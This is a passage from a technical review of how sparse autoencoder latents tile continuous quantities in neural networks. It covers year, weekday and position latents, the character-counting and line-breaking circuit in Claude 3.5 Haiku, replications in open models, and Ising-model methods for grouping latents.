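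The reconstructions are more direct evidence of tiling. Decoding with a few latents recovered only local pieces of a manifold. Adding latents filled in more pieces, giving an approximation made of straight segments.

### Decades and final digits

The year latents had smooth, overlapping tuning curves, as tiling predicts. But in most of the SAEs, some of these latents carried information about the decade, while the others responded to the final digit and so fired every ten years.

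A latent that fires at ten-year intervals has about 20 separate receptive fields across 199 years (author's arithmetic). It is a tile only for position within a decade, because it doesn't pick out a single stretch of the year manifold. A helix with one turn per decade would produce such latents, because its projection onto a direction perpendicular to its axis peaks once per turn.

Tokenisation offers a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1 8B has single tokens for whole numbers only up to 999 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*), and its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1987 into "198" and "7". The researchers recorded the SAE's latents at the last token, where a latent for years ending in seven could just be a latent for the token "7".

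The decade latents are better evidence that the SAE covers a range of years, because the decade comes from the previous token and the model has to carry it forward. But every year from 1980 to 1989 shares the token "198", so a latent that responded only to this token would have a tuning curve that is flat across the decade and drops sharply at both ends. A decade latent whose activation rises and falls gradually from year to year must combine information from both tokens.

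### Weekdays and colours

For weekdays, the researchers sampled points throughout the space of the top three principal components, passed each point through the SAE, and coloured it by its most active latent. They sized each point by its reconstruction error to indicate where real activations were likely to lie. Different latents were most active near different days.

The boundaries depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, like slices of a cake, while L1 SAEs divided it with straight cuts. The encoder can explain this. Two latents i and j are equally active where

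(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x = cⱼ − cᵢ

If the offsets are equal, this boundary passes through the origin, and making x longer doesn't change which latent is stronger. If they differ, the boundary misses the origin, and a stronger "Tuesday" can have a different strongest latent than a weaker one. The SAEs take the same activations as input, so at least some boundaries come from the SAE design rather than from divisions in the model.

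The coloured map also hides overlap, because each point shows only the most active latent. The seven smooth weekday latents from the first section, whose receptive fields overlap, would produce seven clean sectors, and so would seven latents that never fired together. The map shows that latents prefer particular days, but it can't distinguish shattering from smoother forms of tiling.

Colour latents had what Bhalla and colleagues call mixed selectivity across hue, meaning that the latents didn't divide neatly into one hue range each. Plotting a surface against only one of its coordinates may partly explain this. For example, a latent for dark colours of every hue would look unselective on a hue axis, though it covers a definite region of the bowl. Sentence-length latents also showed mixed selectivity, perhaps partly because the sentences varied in content.

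### Different latents, similar coordinates

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another using optimal transport, which matches two collections so as to minimize the total difference between matched items and can split one item's weight among several partners. They compared latents by decoder direction, by activations on random text, and by activations on points from a single manifold.

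The SAEs' decoder directions matched poorly, and their activations on random text matched slightly better but showed no clear alignment. On points from one manifold, the SAEs matched closely. The researchers conclude that different SAEs preserve the same geometry even when they divide it among different latents.

This fits the theoretical result that rotating a tiling of an evenly filled circle does not change the loss. However, the restricted comparison is also an easier test, because all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly well. Along one manifold these activations differ mainly in one quantity, so two SAEs can differ in few ways. If we rotate the seven weekday latents by half the gap between neighbours, each new tuning curve still has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with each of the two nearest old ones (author's arithmetic). Two SAEs can therefore match closely on a manifold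 even if their boundaries between latents differ, so a close match does not show that the latents correspond to natural divisions.

### Numbers: a curve without measured latents

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent whole numbers. Most of their detailed analysis covers GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They ran it on the numbers 0 to 360 and took the Fourier transform of the activations along the number line, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. They found strong components at periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the largest principal component also rose roughly in proportion to the number.

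They combined these patterns in a generalised helix. For a number a, they model the activation as a linear combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The formula includes a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one. Its formula uses nine functions, but sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a, so the embedding dimension is at most eight (author's arithmetic).

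The reported Fourier peaks suggest that the period of ten reflects an arrangement among the final digits, rather than just ten separate concepts, one per digit. If the digits' directions were perpendicular and equally long, the Fourier transform would be equally strong at periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2 (author's arithmetic), but the reported peaks include only three of these. Each number up to 361 is a single token in GPT-J, so the pattern can't come from a separate token for the final digit, as the pattern for years might.

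Numbers left out of the fit also continued the pattern of the others, while a helix fitted to a shuffled order of the numbers had no causal effect on the model's answers. For addition, replacing an activation with its helix fit preserved most of the activation's effect on the answer. The fit did worse than the same number of principal components on three of five other tasks, so the helix may not be the whole representation.

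This study found the curve but did not examine SAE latents, so it provides no direct evidence of tiling. It does suggest what tuning curves to expect. A latent that points towards seven in the plane of period ten would have the activation

ReLU(cos(2π(a − 7)/10) − t)

If the threshold t is above 0.81, the latent fires only on numbers ending in seven. If t is lower, it also fires on numbers ending in six and eight (author's arithmetic). So latents for a single final digit, such as those in the year data, are compatible with either a circle of digits or ten separate concepts.

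### Token position in GPT-2

GPT-2 provides a cleaner test because it has a fixed table of position vectors. It learns a vector of 768 numbers for each of its 1,024 positions and adds that vector to the token's embedding before the first layer. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that these vectors form a helix in GPT-2 small, with three dimensions explaining about 90 per cent of their variance. Of the nine GPT-2 models he plotted, all except the largest of OpenAI's versions had a clear helix. In OpenAI's models, the earliest positions were more spread out than later ones.

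Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied an SAE trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small. They could compute this input exactly for every combination of token and position, so they did not need a template. The SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. About 50 of its 24,576 latents responded to position, and their responses varied little between tokens.

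Each positional latent's input to the ReLU was close to a sine wave, as expected from the projection of a helix. The input rose above zero only once in the 128 positions, so each latent's activation had a single bump. Together, the bumps covered the whole range. For position, researchers have therefore seen both the curve and the latents that tile it.

The first few positions each had one or more latents of their own, while later positions shared theirs. This pattern follows the spacing of the vectors, with more latents where the curve is more stretched out. Frequency probably doesn't explain it, because every position occurs equally often in sequences of 128 tokens. Although positions are whole numbers, most latents cover several of them, so these latents divide up a curve rather than simply representing individual positions.

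After position 128, latents tuned to early positions fired again at much later ones, as we would expect if the wave repeated on the next turn of the helix. A plot of only the first 128 positions would have made each latent look like a detector for a single region.

The constant-intensity case in the synthetic experiments may help explain why position takes so many latents. Each position has one vector, so its intensity can't vary independently of position, whereas a weekday can be represented more or less strongly. The vector's length does differ between positions. According to Gibson (2025), it varies only moderately after the first 100 tokens, so most of the positions this SAE saw come before the length settles.

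The code for position looks different deeper in the same model. Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In each SAE, one of the two most frequently active latents fired more strongly as the text went on, and the other fired more strongly towards the beginning. They were active on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens. A straight manifold would produce two opposite ramps like these, which represent early and late without dividing the range into many pieces.

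Other latents at this layer do have limited ranges. Dorrell describes one that fires on 6 to 38 per cent of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never afterwards. When he applied the same SAE to layer 6, this latent fired on every token in those positions. A latent's tuning curve therefore depends on the layer where it is measured. The change here probably also reflects a poor fit, since the SAE left 47 per cent of the variance unexplained at layer 6, compared with 14 per cent at layer 8.

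### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

With images, researchers can set a continuous variable to any value. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the earlier tests of curve neurons to SAE latents, using artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. It plotted responses in standard deviations to show how unusual each one was, and drew tuning curves around a circle of orientations. It found some latents that fill gaps between the neurons and others that closely match known neurons.

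These receptive fields were measured on a truly continuous quantity, so they are good evidence that latents tile orientation. But the paper plots only a subset of the new latents and presents its results as examples, so it doesn't establish how evenly the full set covers the circle. The network's own neurons already tile orientation, which means the SAE extended an existing pattern.

The sparsity penalty also affected the tuning. One neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations, and the SAE represented it mainly with three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. In SAEs trained with a larger L1 penalty, the latent for both orientations became weaker and the single-orientation latents became stronger. A tuning curve with two peaks may therefore result from incomplete separation by the SAE rather than from a property of the manifold.

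### What tiling does to labels

Researchers often label a latent by having a language model read texts on which it fires and write a short description of what they share. If those texts have the highest activations, they come from near the peak of the latent's tuning curve, so the label describes the value at the peak rather than the quantity itself.

For example, someone who searched the labels for "temperature" could miss both the cold-weather and extreme-heat latents that Goodfire displays. These two latents could be an opposite pair that covers the whole temperature line, which would be closer to capture than to fine tiling. A latent that peaks at mild temperatures would be evidence of tiling.

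Sampling texts at different activation levels helps only partly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* drew examples from ten equal intervals between zero and each latent's maximum activation, which shows weak responses as well as strong ones. But a latent that peaks at 50 degrees Fahrenheit may fire equally weakly at 35 and 65, so its activation alone doesn't indicate which side of the peak a text is on. The activations of neighbouring latents would distinguish the two cases, but a system that labels one latent at a time doesn't use them.

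Chughtai and Lau point out that they could describe each positional latent accurately and still lose the geometry of the positions. A common test of a label is whether it predicts when the latent fires, and "tokens near position 60" would pass. No test of a single label can reveal that it leaves out the latent's place between those for positions 50 and 70, because that ordering is a property of the group.

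## Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

GPT-2 gets token position from a table of vectors, but a model has to compute other kinds of position. One is the number of characters since the last line break, which matters in text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, computes this count and uses it to break lines. The paper is the most detailed case study of a tiled variable, because it covers the latents, the underlying curve and the computation that uses the curve.

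### The task

In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long after the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its leading space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should predict a line break. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model needs the line width, the current character count, the number of characters remaining and the length of a word it has not yet produced. The input does not contain any of these numbers. The model receives each token as an arbitrary ID that does not indicate its length, and it has to infer the line width from earlier lines.

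For test data, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width and usually broke lines in the right place by the third line.

### Ten latents for 150 counts

The latents come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with a dictionary of ten million latents. To find the ones that track the count, the researchers averaged each latent's activation at every count. They kept latents with smooth tuning curves whose average activation varied strongly across counts. Ten latents met these criteria.

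Each of the ten latents fires on one stretch of the line. For example, one fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. At most character counts, two latents are active, one fading as the next grows, so this is tiling with clear overlap, not shattering. The receptive fields widen towards the end of the line, plausibly because small errors in the estimated token lengths add up and make late counts less precise.

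The researchers found ten latents partly because they required smooth tuning curves, which excluded any latent that tracks the count more irregularly.

Dictionaries of three different sizes produced very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call this division of the curve "canonical", and take the result as evidence that larger dictionaries do not keep splitting this manifold more finely. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the division, an anchor that an evenly filled circle lacks.

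However, the latents did split in another way. Three fire at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one does so at every line width, one responds more to wide lines, and one responds more to positions near the line's end. They seem to tile a surface whose coordinates are the count and the line width. A larger dictionary could have many more latents for such combinations without dividing the count more finely.

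### The curve beneath the latents

The researchers averaged Haiku's activation vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95 per cent of the variance. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six.

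They then reconstructed the activations from the ten latents alone and averaged the results in the same way. The reconstructed curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. Ten latents is more than the six that strict capture would allow, but far fewer than the 150 counts they represent.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the latents and the manifold as two views of one object. The curve gives a single coordinate for the whole line. The latents give approximate local coordinates, because the active pair shows which stretch of the curve a point is on, and the balance between their activations shows how far along that stretch it is. The two descriptions match only up to the dictionary's reconstruction error. Some latents also depend on line width, which a curve parameterized by character count alone leaves out.

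The smooth averages are good but incomplete evidence of continuity. Classifiers trained to read the count from individual activation vectors were typically off by about five characters. Averaging over all tokens with a true count of 42, for example, therefore mixes points that represent somewhat lower and higher counts, which could hide clumps a few characters wide. It should not hide ten separate clumps, one per latent, because those would be much further apart.

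Ordinary linear regression would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the count from the activation vector with an R² of 0.985, but Haiku could store the count either along a single direction or on a curve that curls while advancing steadily along one axis and give this same result.

Two interventions show that Haiku uses this subspace. In one, the researchers zeroed the activation's components along the leading principal directions at an early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. In the other, they changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for another, on the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers. Making this change only within the six-dimensional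 subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

### Ringing

Vectors for neighbouring counts have a high cosine similarity, as on any smooth curve. As the counts move further apart, the similarity falls below zero, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this oscillation *ringing*, a term from signal processing. The same pattern appears among the average activations, the classifiers' weight vectors and the latents' decoder directions.

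Ringing arises when a curve that needs many dimensions has to fit into a few. Suppose we want vectors for points round a circle, each similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with as many dimensions as points. With fewer, the best approximation, measured by squared error in the table of similarities, keeps only the table's leading eigenvectors. On a circle, these are again sines and cosines of low frequency, so the approximation loses the high frequencies.

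With five dimensions, what survives is a constant, a sine and cosine that complete one wave per turn, and another pair that completes two. If the original peak was very narrow, these all have nearly equal weight, and two points separated by an angle θ have the similarity

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This curve starts at 1, reaches zero at 72 degrees, dips to −0.25 near 104 degrees, returns to zero at 144 degrees and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees (author's arithmetic). A sharp peak needs high-frequency waves, and without them the low-frequency waves cannot cancel everywhere away from the peak.

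Gurnee and colleagues also built a physical model that produces the waves without having them built in. They simulated 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space and arranged their order as a closed loop. Each point attracts the six points on either side of it in the loop and repels the rest. The points settle into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them show two rings. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more. In three dimensions the result resembles the seam of a baseball, much like the shapes Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

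The paper's claim that rippled curves are optimal is relative to this model, in which forces keep close counts similar and push all other counts apart. The researchers chose the range of attraction to match their classifiers' error. The simulation shows that this rule produces ripples when dimensions are scarce, but not that training leads Haiku to organize counts by the same rule. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts similar ripples from word statistics alone.

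Haiku's curve is close to the Fourier version, which uses only sines and cosines. Fourier components explain at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The match is imperfect partly because Haiku's receptive fields widen along the line, unlike the sines and cosines.

### What the extra dimensions are for

If a model stored the count as the length of a vector along one direction, it would have to make the last vector far longer than the first to separate 150 counts by a reliable margin. Transformers also rescale activation vectors between layers, which removes most of the difference in length and leaves mainly the angle to tell counts apart. The points on a straight line span an angle of at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long the line is.

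If 150 counts lay along such a line on a sphere of radius one, neighbouring counts would be at most 0.021 apart on average. A full circle doubles this to 0.042. A six-dimensional curve that gives equal weight to waves with one, two and three cycles per turn has a length of 13.6, which puts neighbouring counts 0.090 apart, more than four times as far as on the line (author's arithmetic). The drawback is ringing, because the tight curling brings distant parts of the curve closer together.

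A curled curve also lets Haiku compare the character count c with the line width w. A linear operation on a single number can only rescale it, so comparing c and w that way gives a multiple of c × w, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where the line is about to end. In two or more dimensions, a linear operation can rotate the curve, and Haiku uses rotations to detect the end of a line.

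### From token lengths to a count

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, do most of the counting. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of the activation vectors of that token and all earlier ones, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The weights always sum to one, so a head can average token lengths but cannot directly add them.

The previous line break provides a way round this. In a simplified version from the paper, a head gives a fixed weight α to each of the j tokens since the break and leaves the remaining weight, 1 − αj, on the break itself. If the break contributes nothing and a token of length ℓ contributes ℓ times a fixed vector v, the head's output is

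α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)v

which is proportional to the character count. This scheme works for at most 1/α tokens, and it puts every count on one straight line.

Haiku's first-layer heads do something similar but cover different parts of the line. For about the first four tokens, one head puts nearly all its attention on the line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Later it spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens, with none on the break. Its output then defaults to a count of about 40, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long. In between, its output blends the two.

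Each of these heads writes along an almost straight line, but the heads respond at different points, so their sum bends. A single head could not produce the curve from uncurved inputs, because its output is a linear combination of those inputs. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and 11 heads across the two layers reach 0.97. Over the next few layers, the similarity peaks become narrower and the rings become stronger, as the Fourier account predicts for a curve that bends more.

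The researchers left out the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, because attention affects the count representation about four times as much.

### Rotating one curve against another

At line-break tokens, Haiku represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, which has its own family of latents. To compute how close the current line is to its end, the model has to compare a point on the count curve with a point on the width curve.

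A head's attention weights depend on how well the query, a vector computed from the current token, matches the key, a vector computed from an earlier token. In the activations, count and width vectors are most similar when the count and width are equal, but their cosine similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the linear maps of what Gurnee and colleagues call a *boundary head*, the similarity reaches almost 1 and peaks instead at widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

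Fourier components explain how one linear map can do this at every count. Suppose count and width have the same coordinates, with pairs such as cos ωc and sin ωc, and faster pairs such as cos 2ωc and sin 2ωc. Rotating the first pair by ωε and the second by 2ωε moves every count c to the position of c + ε. The match with a width w is then

a₁ cos ω(w − c − ε) + a₂ cos 2ω(w − c − ε) + …

where the a's are positive weights. It is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. A curve from the physical model would generally not allow this, because no linear map slides an arbitrary rippled curve along itself. Repulsion between distant counts can therefore explain the ripples but not the ease of comparison.

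A single boundary head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its response rises to a peak and then falls. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets. One head's response varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs is an evenly spaced curve, and two principal components account for 92 per cent of its variance. Removing the plane spanned by these components again harmed predictions of line breaks most. Changing the number of remaining characters represented in the plane changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

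The researchers also disrupted the count by changing only the text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the line break, and Haiku no longer predicted a break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

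### The decision to break

About a third of the way through the network, some latents fire when the end of the line is near, whatever word comes next. Later latents combine this with the predicted word. Some fire only when that word is too long to fit on the line, and they make a line break more likely. Others fire when the word barely fits, and they make a break less likely.

Late in the network, the average vectors for characters remaining and for next-word length trace two curves that bend only moderately and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Adding one vector from each curve therefore gives a grid of points. A flat boundary along the grid's diagonal separates the cases where the next word is longer than the remaining space from the rest. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors come from Haiku's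 wrong guesses about the next word.

The account of this last step does not cover how Haiku handles words of several tokens or several plausible next words of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### Latents and geometry as explanations

The researchers used the latents to find the circuit. They had first tried studying line breaking with only probes (simple models trained to read a quantity from the activations) and interventions, and had made little progress. They did not yet know that line width and character count were separate quantities, or that Haiku represents the width only on line-break tokens. They found both quantities and the heads that connect them by using an attribution graph, which maps how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

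The geometry made the comparison between count and width much simpler. If ten latents covered the count and ten covered the width, describing one boundary head would take 100 pairwise weights, and describing three would take 300 (author's arithmetic). The geometric description takes one rotation per head. After finding one boundary head, the researchers also reasoned from the geometry that others must exist to supply the curvature in the output, and then found them.

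Gurnee and colleagues think a latent-by-latent description can be true but needlessly complicated, and they call the added complexity a "complexity tax". The geometric description also takes work, because someone has to know the variable, vary it in controlled text and work out the shape. The researchers had no such variable for the parts of the circuit that choose the next word, so they relied on latents alone there.

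### Replications in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated much of the study on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested whether each model predicted the line breaks. The GPT-2 models predicted them only 12 to 20 per cent of the time. Pythia 410M, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 64 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B reached 78 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that exposure to wrapped text in training matters more than size.

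For seven models, they used linear regression to find the layer where the count was easiest to read, then applied PCA to the average activations there.

| Model | Best layer | R² of linear regression | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
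| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The stronger models had smooth, ordered curves like Haiku's, but their best layers came later. Three components captured nearly all the variance in these models, whereas six captured 95 per cent in Haiku. The regression scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia 160M scored slightly higher than Pythia 410M but predicted only 36 per cent of the breaks. Gemma 3 4B had a low score even though the Gemma 3 models predicted at least 64 per cent, perhaps because a curve can separate counts well without advancing steadily in any one direction.

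Sinii and Balagansky also found that the leading two components turn with a period of about 155 characters in three of the models, and noted that this is close to the line width. The match may mean little, because they computed the components from counts spanning one 150-character line, and any curve that circles its centre about once over that range will have a period near 150.

In public SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, they ranked latents by how much their average activation varied with position. The 20 highest-ranked latents in each SAE had peaks across almost the whole line. Many had a hill-shaped tuning curve, such as a Llama latent that peaks near 62 characters, although GPT-2's curves were less clean and peaked mostly near the ends of the line. The latents' automatic labels often sounded plausible but did not describe their role in tracking position. Gurnee and colleagues had the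 same trouble when they browsed the texts that activate Haiku's latents. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their differences became clear only on text with controlled line widths.

Every line in the open-model test had the same maximum width, so a latent that peaks 62 characters after the last line break also peaks about 88 characters before the next one is due. These tuning curves cannot show whether a latent tracks the character count or the space remaining on the line. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

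To check whether the latents account for the curve, Sinii and Balagansky projected the average activations onto the span of the selected decoder directions. For Llama and Gemma 2, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five components. This test is easier to pass than the one on Haiku, because a projection can use each direction in any amount, positive or negative, while Gurnee and colleagues used the latents' actual activations.

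Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, added causal evidence for Llama 3.1 8B. They also found the character count easiest to read at layer 5, where three components held 97 per cent of the variance. Removing those three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every line width they tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

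They then trained the model to bring its layer-5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training had also made the helix only slightly cleaner. An ideal helix explained 0.73 of the variance afterward, up from 0.69. Llama needs the helix to break lines, but most of the improvement must come from changes outside the helix's three coordinates.

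Another replication, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), tests whether the tiles belong to the network itself. It studied Gemma 3 4B with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Of eight latents with a clean peak at some position in the line, seven had nearly the same tuning curve as a single neuron in that MLP, and most of these also had similar weights. The model's own neurons tile the line in this layer, as InceptionV1's neurons tile orientation, so the sparsity penalty did not create the division. The result may not carry over to Haiku's ten latents, because a transcoder reproduces the output of the layer that contains the neurons, whereas Haiku's early count comes mainly from attention.

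Tiling also seems to depend on the quantity being represented. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They found one-dimensional manifolds with tiling latents for quantities the model can compute from the token itself. Quantities that require information from several positions, or from the meaning of the text, had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Character count doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because Haiku adds it up across many tokens and still represents it on a clean curve.

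## Recovering whole groups: co-activation and other dictionary designs

Gurnee and colleagues could pick out ten counting latents because they knew which quantity to vary. When the quantity is unknown, decoder directions and records of which latents fire on which tokens can help identify the latents that belong together. A more drastic option is to change the dictionary so that a single entry represents a whole manifold, which removes the need to regroup latents.

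### Why co-occurrence can miss a manifold

The simplest way to group latents by activity is to put two together if they often fire on the same token. This rule finds latents that capture a manifold, because the same few fire at every point on it, but it misses latents that shatter the manifold. For example, the Tuesday and Friday latents never fire on the same token, so the rule can't distinguish them from an unrelated pair, such as the Tuesday latent and a latent for French cheese.

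Latents can also co-occur often without belonging to the same group. A latent that fires on nearly every token will co-occur with almost every other latent, and latents for two separate concepts may fire together because the concepts belong to the same topic. Bhalla and colleagues therefore distinguish structural co-activation, which comes from sharing a manifold, from correlational co-occurrence, which comes from the text.

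Latents that exclude each other can be detected because they fire together less often than chance predicts, but this takes a lot of data when the latents are rare. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 1,000, they should fire together about once in a million tokens. Seeing no joint firing in a million tokens is almost no evidence of exclusion, while seeing none in a hundred million would be strong evidence (author's arithmetic).

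### The Ising model

To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues fit a model that physicists developed for magnets and that neuroscientists later applied to populations of neurons. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active on a token and −1 if it is not, however strongly it fires. The Ising model gives each on–off pattern s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ absorbs how often latent i fires overall, so a latent that is active everywhere gets a large field and weak couplings. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how i and j depend on each other once the state of every other latent is fixed. When j switches on, the odds that i is also on change by a factor of exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about seven, and a coupling of zero means that i and j are independent given the rest.

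This conditioning is the advantage over a plain correlation. If latents A and C each tend to fire with B but have no other connection, A and C are correlated, but their coupling is zero. However, the model can only condition on latents that exist, so if two concepts co-occur because of a topic that no latent represents, the coupling between them remains. This may partly explain why grouping by firing statistics did worse on Jerpelea and Ananthram's correlated features.

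Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern, and 512 latents have about 10¹⁵⁴ of them. Bhalla and colleagues use pseudo-likelihood instead, which predicts each latent from all the others:

P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1/(1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

This is a logistic regression for each latent, with the constraint that Jᵢⱼ equals Jⱼᵢ. The fit maximises the product of these probabilities over all latents and tokens. It also penalises couplings, and the strength of the penalty is chosen using an information criterion that counts extra couplings against the model. The number of couplings grows with the square of the dictionary's size, from about 131,000 for 512 latents to 537 million for 32,768 (author's arithmetic).

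### The signs in a group of three

Suppose three latents respond to cold, mild and hot temperatures. The table shows the expected signs of their couplings in each regime, along with ρ, the average sign.

| Regime | Latents that fire together | Cold–mild | Mild–hot | Cold–hot | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | All three | + | + | + | 1 |
| Shattering | None | − | − | − | −1 |
| Dilution | Cold with mild, or mild with hot | + | + | − | ⅓ |

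A real group must be much larger than the manifold's embedding dimension to count as shattered or diluted, so the example illustrates only the signs.

The conditioning helps in the diluted case. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 tokens concern temperature. The cold and mild latents fire together on half of them, and the mild and hot latents fire together on the other half. Cold and hot never fire together, but only 2.5 joint firings would be expected by chance, so observing none is unremarkable. Among the 1,000 tokens on which the mild latent fires, 250 joint firings of cold and hot would be expected by chance and there are none, so the fitted coupling between them will be strongly negative.

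Under shattering, no third latent marks the tokens that concern temperature. Each pair of latents would then fire together by chance about once in the whole sample, and a penalised fit would probably leave the couplings near zero. A small overlap can even turn a coupling positive. If the cold and mild latents fire together on only ten of the 1,000 temperature tokens, their coupling is about +0.55 (author's arithmetic).

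Negative couplings are therefore a reliable sign of shattering only when the quantity is common or when another latent indicates its presence. In Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, each shape is present in one vector out of twelve, far more often than most texts mention a temperature.

### From couplings to groups

Bhalla and colleagues next apply Louvain community detection to the absolute values |J|. This algorithm moves items between groups to make the connections inside each group stronger than chance would predict. Taking absolute values puts latents that exclude each other in the same community, just like latents that fire together.

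A community is only a candidate group, so the researchers run PCA on its activations and look for a spectral gap, a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. A drop after the second component would suggest that two coordinates account for most of the variation in the group's activity.

This check may reject good groups because it uses the latents' activations rather than the vectors they decode to. For the seven smooth weekday latents in the first section, six components hold about 27, 27, 16, 16, 7 and 7 per cent of the variance on an evenly filled circle. If only one latent fires at a time, the six components hold nearly equal shares. Neither case has a sharp gap after the second component, although every decoded vector lies in the same plane (author's arithmetic). Running PCA on the decoded vectors would avoid the problem.

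On the synthetic mixtures, the procedure recovered groups without any labels, and decoding them reproduced the topology and geometry of all eight types of shape.

### Five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues then compared five ways to measure how closely two latents in a Llama SAE are related:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the conditional co-activation probability, which is how often one fires given that the other does
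- the Pearson correlation of their activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares the rate of joint firing with chance
- the Ising coupling

A good measure should give high values to pairs of latents from the same manifold and low values to pairs from different manifolds. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most cleanly, while decoder similarity and Pearson correlation did not separate them. The researchers argue that belonging to a manifold depends on how latents fire rather than on their decoder directions. Latents that capture the same manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and those that tile neighbouring regions need not have similar directions.

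The test is very small. It uses the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature, which gives nine pairs within manifolds and 27 between them. The researchers judged the result from heat maps and gave no numerical score.

The choice of latents may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues took them from their supervised selection procedure. If this is the greedy method behind restricted R², it removes each chosen direction before picking the next, so it favours latents that point in different directions. On an evenly tiled weekday circle, after picking Monday, it would pick a day two places away rather than a neighbouring day (author's arithmetic).

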